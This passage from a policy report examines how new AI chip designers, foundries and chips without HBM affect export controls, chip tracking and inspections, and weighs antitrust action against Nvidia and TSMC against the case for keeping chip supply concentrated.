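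The most ambitious newcomer is Terafab, a $16.8 billion complex in Texas that Elon Musk plans to build to supply Tesla, SpaceX and xAI (Yu, 2026, *Inside Terafab*). Builders had poured some of the concrete foundations by late September (Jin, 2026, *Крупнейший в мире завод по производству чипов Terafab*). HardverFokusz.hu's *Az Intel és Elon Musk közös Terafabot épít* (2026) reports that Terafab will license Intel's 14A process. Terafab's managers have also been talking to TSMC, which would not license its technology but might help build and maintain the factory in return for leasing some of its capacity.

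Terafab has reportedly begun ordering equipment from ASML of the Netherlands, Lam Research and KLA of the United States, and Tokyo Electron of Japan. TSMC relies on the same companies. A new factory therefore gives buyers another place to order chips, but its supply chain is still under American and allied control. The foreign direct product rule can apply to chips from Samsung's Korean factories or from Rapidus as it does to TSMC's, and factories in Texas are directly subject to American law.

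Foundry checks would still become less reliable, because a customer hiding its identity could try Samsung or Intel if TSMC turned it away. A foundry that badly needs orders also has more reason to accept a suspicious one. But with other foundries available, the United States could more credibly threaten TSMC with penalties.

Terafab is meant to make, package and test processors and memory on one site, mostly for Musk's own companies. This would pose another problem, because no independent foundry would check those orders. Inspectors enforcing an agreed limit could count the output of one large site fairly easily, but only if the American government let them in.

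### Chips without HBM or the newest process

GlobalFoundries, an American foundry, made Groq's first chip on an older 14-nanometre process, and the chip kept a model's data in on-chip memory instead of HBM. Groq's published speed of 750 trillion 8-bit operations per second still gives the chip a TPP of 6,000, which is above the main American limit of 4,800.

However, the foundry checks could have missed the chip because its 26.8 billion transistors are below BIS's current limit of 30 billion. A chip just below the 40-billion limit planned for 2029 would have a TPP of about 9,000 if it had the same TPP per transistor. Chinese designers can no longer use this exemption, but a company elsewhere that secretly worked for a Chinese designer might be able to.

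The January 2026 rule on licensed sales to China has another gap. Its limit on memory bandwidth counts only DRAM, the type of memory in HBM. Groq's chip could read its on-chip memory at about 80,000 gigabytes per second, 12 times the limit, but none of that bandwidth would count.

However, on-chip memory takes up a lot of silicon. Groq's chip held only 230 megabytes, so a model with 70 gigabytes of parameters, which would fit on one H100, would need at least 305 Groq chips. To run one copy, a smuggler would have to move hundreds of chips and the equipment to connect them.

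Nvidia now sells the successor to Groq's chips, so Groq's design, which keeps data in on-chip memory, has reached mass production without adding an independent seller. Cerebras also uses on-chip memory. Its latest processor has about 4 trillion transistors, more than 130 times BIS's limit, so no foundry could mistake it for a harmless chip.

Intel is taking another approach with Crescent Island, an AI chip that uses LPDDR5X, a type of memory common in phones and laptops. Hart (2026) reports in *Intel's $2.1B Foundry Loss Fuels Open AI Chip Play* that the chip has 480 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 1.5 terabytes per second. Suppose a model has 400 gigabytes of parameters and reads all of them for each piece of text it produces. One Crescent Island could hold the model and read the parameters in 0.27 seconds, while three H200s working together could read them in 0.03 seconds. Crescent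 Island could serve many users at once by sharing each reading among them, but each user would wait longer for an answer than with the H200s.

Controls on HBM do not affect either design. This matters most if Chinese companies copy these designs, since Huawei is short of HBM but its foundry, SMIC, seems to have wafers to spare. If SMIC made chips like Groq's first one on 10,000 wafers a month, with 25 working chips per wafer, it would produce 3 million a year. Together they would have the processing speed of about 1.1 million H100s, more than Huawei's expected output in 2026, but only as much memory as 8,600 H100s. They could run models quickly for users if each model were spread across many chips, but they would be a poor substitute for HBM-based chips in training.

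An agreed limit on AI development would also be harder to enforce if older, 14-nanometre processes could produce competitive AI chips. Inspectors would have to watch more factories, and companies could equip those factories with older lithography machines, which are easier to obtain than EUV machines.

### How the cases compare

| Type of challenger | Export thresholds | Foundry checks | Chip tracking | Agreed limit on AI development |
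|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designers using TSMC, such as AMD and Cerebras | Same force, more designs to check | Same force, more designers to vet | Harder with each new seller, easier if the designer only rents out its chips | Little change |
| Cloud companies selling their own chips, such as Google | Same force | Same force | Much harder, because chips leave the designer's data centres | Slightly harder, with more owners to inspect |
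| Other foundries, such as Samsung and Intel | Same force | Weaker, because disguised customers can try several foundries | Little change if every foundry records its chips | Harder, with more factories to inspect |
| Chips without HBM or the newest process | TPP still applies, but limits on memory can miss them | Weaker, because transistor counts can miss efficient chips | Little change for each chip, but users may need far more of them | Harder if many more factories can make useful chips |

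With the exception of Samsung, the companies furthest along in 2026 do the least to weaken manufacturing controls. Google and AMD are selling large numbers of chips that TSMC makes, while Intel, Rapidus and Terafab have yet to make AI chips in volume for other companies' data centres.

### How much the extra sellers matter

The main argument for worrying about new chip companies is that they could make sales harder to investigate afterward. If five companies had supplied Megaspeed, each through four sales channels, American investigators would have needed 20 sets of sales records instead of Nvidia's alone. New companies may also have small compliance teams and a strong need for revenue.

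More varied hardware would give inspectors more work. One way to verify a training run is to repeat short stretches of it, but different chips round numbers in slightly different ways, so their results may not match exactly. Inspectors might therefore need a trusted cluster of each type of chip. They would also need a fair way to compare the chips under a shared limit.

Competition could also end some monitoring that no law requires, such as Nvidia's demand for neoclouds' customer lists. Lower prices would help small buyers too, including those hardest for governments to monitor.

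However, all the challengers given as examples in the table are in the United States or an allied country, and their factories depend on much the same equipment, so governments can apply the same rules to them. Most of the chips also go to a few large buyers, whoever designed them. Futurum Group reports that Anthropic alone wants 5 gigawatts of Broadcom's chips in 2027 and another 10 gigawatts in 2028, and nobody could easily hide data centres of that size.

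This makes challengers a small problem for an agreed limit on the largest training runs, but a bigger one for stopping smugglers who need a few thousand chips. The United States could reduce smuggling by requiring every seller to report its buyers and by sharing the names of buyers that any seller has refused. BIS would need more staff to check the reports, and sellers would need to know that a competitor could not legally take an order they had turned down. These measures would not work on a company that designed its chips abroad and made them without American or allied equipment. Huawei is trying to do that, but none of the challengers discussed here is.

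## Competition policy and the case for keeping supply concentrated

Competition authorities want more companies to make AI chips, so that buyers pay less and depend less on any one seller. But new chip companies would make the chips harder to track, and some plans for governing AI through computing power rely on there being few suppliers. Both policies now affect the same companies. On 3 December 2026, American senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive about smuggled chips, and the next day French officials hosted a G7 competition summit on key inputs to AI, according to Autorité de la concurrence's *G7 French Presidency hosts Competition Summit regarding key inputs into Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

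Competition policy and the policy of keeping supply concentrated conflict most over chip factories. Competition authorities have mainly looked at Nvidia, which designs chips, and more competition in design would weaken government control much less than more competition in manufacturing.

### Where the policies conflict

The OECD describes the supply of AI computing power as several connected markets. Competition policy conflicts with compute governance in any market where new suppliers would make AI chips harder to count or block.

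In chip design, competition conflicts with compute governance mostly over tracking chips after they are sold. The conflict is greater for foundries and their toolmakers, because new foundries make checks on orders less effective and give inspectors more sites to watch. A second maker of EUV machines could matter even more if it were outside the United States and its allies, because it could equip factories that none of them controls. But governments that subsidise factories do far more than competition authorities to spread chip production.

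The problem is milder for the five companies that own most of the world's AI computing power. If a court split one of them in two, inspectors would still have the same data centres to visit. But a developer might find it easier to hide a large training run by dividing it between the two new companies, unless they shared their records.

### How competition law applies to computing power

In *Compute and Antitrust*, Belfield and Hua (2022) argue that competition authorities have neglected computing power even though it is easier to regulate than other inputs to AI. Like Sastry and colleagues, they point out that chips are easier to count than talent, so competition authorities and compute regulators could use many of the same records. A competition authority can also order a company to sell equipment or let competitors use it, whereas employees transferred to a competitor may leave.

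Competition law includes merger control, which can stop a company from buying a competitor or an important supplier. In Europe, it also includes state aid rules, which limit subsidies and so can slow the spread of chip factories. According to Belfield and Hua, the 2022 European Chips Act relaxed those rules to let governments cover the funding gap for a chip factory for the first time, provided that the aid was necessary and proportionate.

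Cartel law restricts agreements between competitors. Belfield and Hua warn that if chip companies agree to build security features into their products, a badly designed agreement could exclude newcomers. For example, the largest sellers might agree to supply only data centres that run a certain location checker. If the checker worked only on their own chips, a startup would have trouble selling to those data centres.

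Abuse-of-dominance rules pose the most direct problem for export enforcement. *Monopolization in Generative AI Market*, a law article, examines three ways a dominant supplier can harm competition in AI: refusing to sell, requiring customers to deal only with it, and making them take one product to get another. Nvidia's security measures can resemble these practices. It turns away suspect buyers, asks neoclouds for their customer lists, and will make foreign neoclouds run its monitoring software.

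Each of these measures could stop smuggling but could also help Nvidia against competitors. For instance, a customer list might reveal which AI companies are considering other chips. A competition authority would have to decide whether a refusal was really about security. Nvidia could defend the refusal more easily if a law required it than if Nvidia had set the condition itself.

### The attempt to buy Arm

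In 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy Arm for about $40 billion. Belfield's 2023 version of *Compute and Antitrust* explains why regulators objected. Many of Nvidia's competitors used Arm's designs, so Nvidia could have restricted or degraded their access. These competitors also gave Arm confidential information about their plans and might have stopped doing so if Nvidia owned it. The European Commission also feared that Nvidia would redirect Arm's research towards its own products.

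Nvidia promised to keep Arm neutral, but the European Commission found the promises inadequate and began an in-depth investigation in October 2021. The US Federal Trade Commission sued to block the acquisition in December, and Britain's competition authority also opposed it. Nvidia abandoned the deal in February 2022, before any of the three had formally prohibited it.

Belfield points out that one important regulator can stop a merger in a global market. A company that operates worldwide can rarely leave a single country out of a deal, and a long investigation may last beyond the date when either side can walk away. Several governments therefore have some power over mergers in the chip industry, whereas American export controls depend mainly on one government.

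Stopping the merger between Nvidia and Arm did not make chips harder to control. Arm has no factories, and its customers still need a foundry to make their chips. The merger would have given Nvidia more power over other chip designers without giving officials any new way to find smuggled chips.

### Antitrust inquiries into Nvidia

Under President Biden, the US Justice Department began investigating Nvidia's conduct, and the inquiry was still open in October 2026. It covers Nvidia's acquisitions, its stakes in other companies and whether it pressured buyers (Stan, 2026, *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports*).

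By then the department was also asking about two deals, one of which was Nvidia's $20 billion licensing agreement with Groq. American companies must notify the authorities before large acquisitions, but a non-exclusive licence generally does not count as one. *The Justice Department is investigating whether Nvidia structured its Groq deal* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that officials are examining whether Nvidia chose a licence to avoid a review.

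The other deal is Nvidia's $12.9 billion purchase of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data. Officials want to know whether it would give Nvidia control of an important distribution point for AI. Nvidia has promised to keep the site open and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027. The department declined to comment on the inquiry but said it would keep prioritising advancing "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for AI. Competition authorities don't usually mention such a priority, which suggests that officials will weigh any case against a wish to help American AI companies.

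Nvidia's financing of its customers could be another target. In August 2026, LeMagIT's *La menace d'un procès antitrust pèserait sur Nvidia* reported that Nvidia risked an antitrust suit over arrangements to help neoclouds pay for its chips. A neocloud that relies on Nvidia for both chips and money may hesitate to buy from AMD.

France has gone furthest in Europe. Its competition authority raised concerns in 2024 about AI developers' dependence on CUDA and about Nvidia's investments in cloud companies. In July 2026 it said its investigation of Nvidia was almost complete (Stanciuc, 2026, *France's antitrust probe into Nvidia is nearing its end, regulator says*), but the case was still open in October. French law allows fines of up to 10 per cent of a company's worldwide revenue. Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025 was about $130 billion, so the maximum fine would be at least $13 billion.

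The European Commission's inquiry is less advanced. Reuters reported in December 2024 that the Commission was asking Nvidia's competitors and customers whether the company bundled its products. In October 2026 Stan mentioned the American and French investigations but no Commission case, so these questions may not have led to formal proceedings.

China's competition regulator announced a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had broken the country's antimonopoly law. The case concerned Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a networking company, which China had approved in 2020 on condition that Nvidia keep supplying Chinese customers on fair terms. American export controls later stopped Nvidia from supplying many of those customers. Nvidia said it obeyed the law.

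That November the White House said China would end its antitrust investigations of American chip companies as part of a trade truce. It is unclear whether China has formally closed the Nvidia case. Both the finding and the promise came during trade talks, so they are weak evidence about how Nvidia treats its customers.

### High prices and private power

Governments that rely on concentration accept that chip buyers will pay more. At Nvidia's profit margin of about 75 per cent, a chip that costs $25 to make sells for $100. At the margin of Nvidia's closest competitor, about 55 per cent, the price would be about $56, or 44 per cent less. If Nvidia had charged its largest cloud customers 44 per cent less in the June quarter of 2026, they would have saved nearly $22 billion.

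TSMC's dominance seems to cost much less than concentration in chip design. TSMC's revenue was roughly $122 billion in 2025, about a third of it from AI chips. If competition from another foundry forced it to cut its AI chip prices by 20 per cent, chip designers would save about $8 billion a year. Most of the possible savings are therefore in chip design, where concentration helps compute governance least.

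Lower prices would not produce many more chips at first. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's assessment that manufacturing, advanced packaging and memory have struggled to keep up with demand. Until they catch up, a price cut would mostly move money from Nvidia to its customers. Competition would increase supply only later, as buyers spent what they saved and suppliers added factories.

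During a shortage, Nvidia also decides which customers get chips first, although it has no public mandate to do so. It has invested in some of the companies that are waiting, which gives it a reason to favour them.

Influence can also spread from chips to the rest of the AI industry. Stucke and Ezrachi, in *Antitrust & AI supply chains*, consider what happens when firms extend their power from one layer of the supply chain to another. Belfield gives the example of OpenAI and Anthropic, which depended on computing partnerships with Microsoft and Google in 2023. Such links are hard to see from market shares alone. Aguirre (2024), in *On Labs and Fabs*, profiled 25 leading companies and examined all 300 pairs.

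### Dependence on Taiwan

Most of TSMC's advanced factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war could stop production. So could a blockade, even without damaging the factories, because Taiwan imports more than 95 per cent of its energy. Earthquakes are a smaller danger. After a strong one in April 2024, TSMC said more than 70 per cent of its machines were working again within ten hours.

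If TSMC stopped production for a year, the world's AI computing power at the end of that year would be around 40 per cent of what it would have been at recent growth rates, plus whatever Samsung, Intel and Chinese factories could add. Existing data centres would keep running, but companies could not expand them much or easily replace broken chips.

A stoppage would slow AI development more abruptly than any current government plan would, and it would hurt the United States and its allies most. SMIC's factories are on the Chinese mainland and might survive a conflict. Huawei's small output would be a much larger share of new AI chips if Nvidia had almost none to sell.

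Some people argue that this dependence protects Taiwan, because a war would also cut China and the United States off from their main source of advanced chips. Export controls weaken that argument, because Chinese companies that can't buy TSMC's best chips lose less if its factories close.

TSMC has begun to spread production. Its Arizona plant made its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in October 2025, though the dies still had to go to Taiwan for advanced packaging. A single company can therefore become less dependent on one island while remaining the main supplier, but its customers have to pay more. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, said in July 2025 that chips from Arizona would cost 5 to 20 per cent more.

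### Nvidia's influence on export controls

Nvidia is a good test of Zingales's argument about the political influence of dominant firms, because export policy has repeatedly moved in the direction the company wanted.

Nvidia strongly opposed the AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration abandoned it in May 2025. This is weak evidence of Nvidia's influence, because the rule came from the previous administration, other technology companies and some foreign governments also disliked it, and the new administration wanted to sell more American AI abroad.

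The evidence is stronger on sales to China. The administration restricted the H20 in April 2025. In July, days after Jensen Huang met President Trump, Nvidia said that officials had promised to grant licences. In December, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States, ABC News reports. Kate Koren, a former Commerce Department official, told Reuters that Nvidia and Huang were "key drivers" of the argument that selling chips to China was good strategy, according to AsiaOne.

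The payment gave the government a financial interest in the sales. If the 25 per cent share applied to all $2.4 billion of licensed chips Nvidia sold to China in its third quarter, the government received about $600 million.

Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, after reports about his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, the cloud company under investigation. Four days later the administration issued the rule on remote access to chips. Koren said the revelations had cast doubt on the argument for China sales and that policy was moving towards tighter controls.

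The timing is consistent with Huang having held back tighter rules, but doesn't prove it. The scandal drew attention to the Megaspeed case and embarrassed the Commerce Department, and both would have put pressure on the administration even if Huang had kept his job. The Treasury had also favoured tougher action than Commerce. Trump described the dispute as between an official who wanted to be friendly with China and one who wanted a "blowup", and called both positions acceptable.

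On 23 November the board reinstated Huang, less than a week after rejecting his offer to return. *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote* (Orton, 2026) reports that it acted after input from senior American officials. *Inside Trump's effort to reinstate Jensen Huang as Nvidia's CEO* (CBS News, 2026) reports that administration officials had spent the weekend planning and offered Nvidia assurances. *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (Huamani and Madhani, 2026) reports that Trump took credit, saying "The board decided to do what we wanted them to do." According to Trump, the attorney general had also confirmed that officials had found nothing to suggest Huang broke the law.

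Nvidia's size helps explain the intervention. Its shares rose 33 per cent when the market opened that day, but by early December the company was still worth over $2 trillion less than at its October peak. Trump said both the company and the American economy needed Huang's leadership to succeed. A government that sees one chip seller this way will find it hard to threaten the company with serious penalties.

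The new controls, including the rule on remote access, stayed in force after Huang's return, and Nvidia said it would apply the rule to data centres worldwide. *Nvidia touts new export control as Huang readies for US Congress hearings* (2026) reports that Nvidia also offered to support efforts in Congress to limit chip transfers. The company formed a board committee on national security and export controls and began looking for a chief compliance officer.

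Even so, Huang kept arguing for sales to China. In a written statement to Congress on 1 December, he opposed tighter controls and said he believed Nvidia had complied with every export control law (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang tells Congress 'national security must set the boundaries'*). He argues that restrictions could give Huawei a protected market, while Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, opposes selling China powerful chips or chipmaking equipment (EconoTimes, 2026, *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls*). Both men have commercial interests in the outcome, since Nvidia sells chips and Anthropic competes with Chinese developers.

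Nvidia's record suggests that it can loosen or delay controls when officials are already divided, but can't dictate policy when Congress and several departments want stricter rules. Law360's *Top Dems Launch Probe Into Trump Admin's Nvidia Dealings* reports that senior Democrats on two committees have opened an inquiry into the administration's dealings with the company.

If the market had more sellers, officials could compare their claims. If Nvidia said that a tracking system was impossible and AMD had already built one, Nvidia would have trouble persuading officials. Sellers would still lobby, sometimes together, as when the Semiconductor Industry Association opposed the Chip Security Act on behalf of many companies.

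### The case for keeping few producers

Barnett wants governments to preserve the concentrated supply chain in case they later need to restrain AI. One reason is that concentration makes tracking cheaper. If each advanced chip factory needed 50 inspectors at $200,000 a year each, inspecting ten factories would cost $100 million a year and inspecting a hundred would cost $1 billion. Even the larger sum is less than 1 per cent of what the five largest cloud companies spent on property and equipment in one quarter.

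The bigger difficulty is getting every country with a factory to let inspectors in, and a government that refuses can offer chips to customers everywhere else. An agreement between three or four governments is much easier to reach and maintain than one between thirty.

Having few producers also makes it easier to limit chip sales. If four companies supply nearly all the chips, a government can negotiate with each of them and compensate them for lost sales. This is harder with fifty companies competing on thin profits, because some may go bankrupt when sales stop, which gives them more reason to resist or cheat. However, four companies that agreed to sell fewer chips would risk breaking cartel law, so the government would have to order the limit or protect the agreement. America's Defense Production Act already allows officials to sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives the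 participants a defence against antitrust claims.

Another argument is that governments could not easily restore concentration once they had lost it. Belfield and Hua said in 2022 that an advanced factory cost around $10 billion and took several years to build. Its owner and the government that had subsidised it would fight any order to close it. Even if the factory closed, its engineers would keep their skills. A government unsure whether it will need strict controls therefore has a reason to wait before helping new countries make advanced chips.

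But waiting can also cause irreversible harm. If a war stops production in Taiwan before factories elsewhere are ready, no government can replace the lost supply in time. The argument for waiting is strongest for factories in countries that might not join an international agreement, and weakest for new TSMC, Samsung or Intel plants in countries that already cooperate on export controls.

### Competition among designers, with checks at the foundry

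Governments could encourage competition in chip design while relying on a few foundries to check every order. This is close to the current American system, and it would reduce prices at the design stage, where concentration raises them most.

The main drawback of BIS approval is that it can become a barrier for newcomers. Many of the designers that BIS first approved were already large, and a startup that waits a year for approval may miss a generation of chips. BIS could reduce this harm by publishing clear criteria and deciding on applications by a fixed date, but it would need more staff to do so without approving unsuitable companies.

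The system also leaves the world dependent on TSMC. A new chip designer can't compete if Nvidia has already reserved the factory capacity the designer needs. Foundry checks do little about chips that a buyer resells or rents out.

### Equal duties on all sellers

A law requiring every AI chip seller to report its buyers and refuse the same prohibited customers could help competition as well as enforcement. Customer lists could go to the government instead of to Nvidia, which finances some neoclouds and competes for their business.

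Compliance costs would fall most heavily on small sellers. A compliance team that costs $5 million a year would take half the revenue of a startup with $10 million in sales, but a tiny share of Nvidia's. It would be safer to make every seller report its buyers, and to give small companies publicly funded software and help from officials, than to exempt them. If Congress exempted companies that sell fewer than, say, 10,000 H100-equivalents a year, a hundred of them could together supply almost a million, more than Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. A smuggler could then buy a few thousand from each without the sales being reported.

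Equal duties could also reduce the incentive to do more than the law requires. Under heavy political pressure, Nvidia chose to require location software for foreign neoclouds. If the law had already set a weaker standard for everyone, Nvidia might have met only that standard.

### Common technical standards for chip security

A common standard would let one inspection system work with chips from many companies. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence works only with Nvidia chips, so governments that adopted it instead would make it harder for buyers to switch to another supplier.

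To avoid the exclusion that Belfield and Hua warn about, governments could specify the required result and let companies choose the method. For example, a standard could require a way to verify that a chip is within 100 km of its registered address, and allow any design that passes an independent test. Startups should be able to help write the standard and license any necessary patents at a low price.

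Setting a standard for every company would take longer than ordering one company to build a feature. Engineers would have to agree on tests, and companies would have a reason to argue for whatever their chips already do. A standard loose enough for every company to meet might be too weak to stop a capable smuggler. Any standard could also become outdated before the next version was ready, so officials would need the power to tighten it quickly after someone found a flaw.

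### The foundry as an essential service

If TSMC remains dominant, governments could regulate it somewhat like an electricity network. They could require it to offer capacity to qualified designers on published terms, keep a record of every AI chip, and maintain enough production outside Taiwan to survive an interruption there. The first requirement would give designers some protection if a larger customer tried to buy all the available capacity.

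European competition law can already require a dominant company to supply others that can't do without its product and couldn't realistically make their own. American courts are much more reluctant to impose such a duty. Any duty to supply would need an exception for customers that fail security checks, and a chip designer would need somewhere to appeal if TSMC used the exception unfairly.

Price regulation could worsen chip shortages in the long run by discouraging investment. Belfield and Hua reported that TSMC's capital spending would reach $44 billion in 2022 and more than $100 billion over three years. TSMC would have less reason to risk spending on that scale if regulators held its profits too low. Regulators would also have to decide which customers to supply when capacity ran out, which would invite lobbying from every large chip designer.

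Authority over TSMC would be another problem. Taiwan could regulate its factories directly, but other governments might not trust it to put their needs first. The United States could pressure TSMC through the American tools it uses, though this would give Washington great power over a foreign company that supplies the whole world. Factories in Arizona, Japan and Germany would give their host countries some direct authority and make production less vulnerable to a war over Taiwan. But TSMC would then have to satisfy several governments, which might disagree about who should get chips in an emergency.
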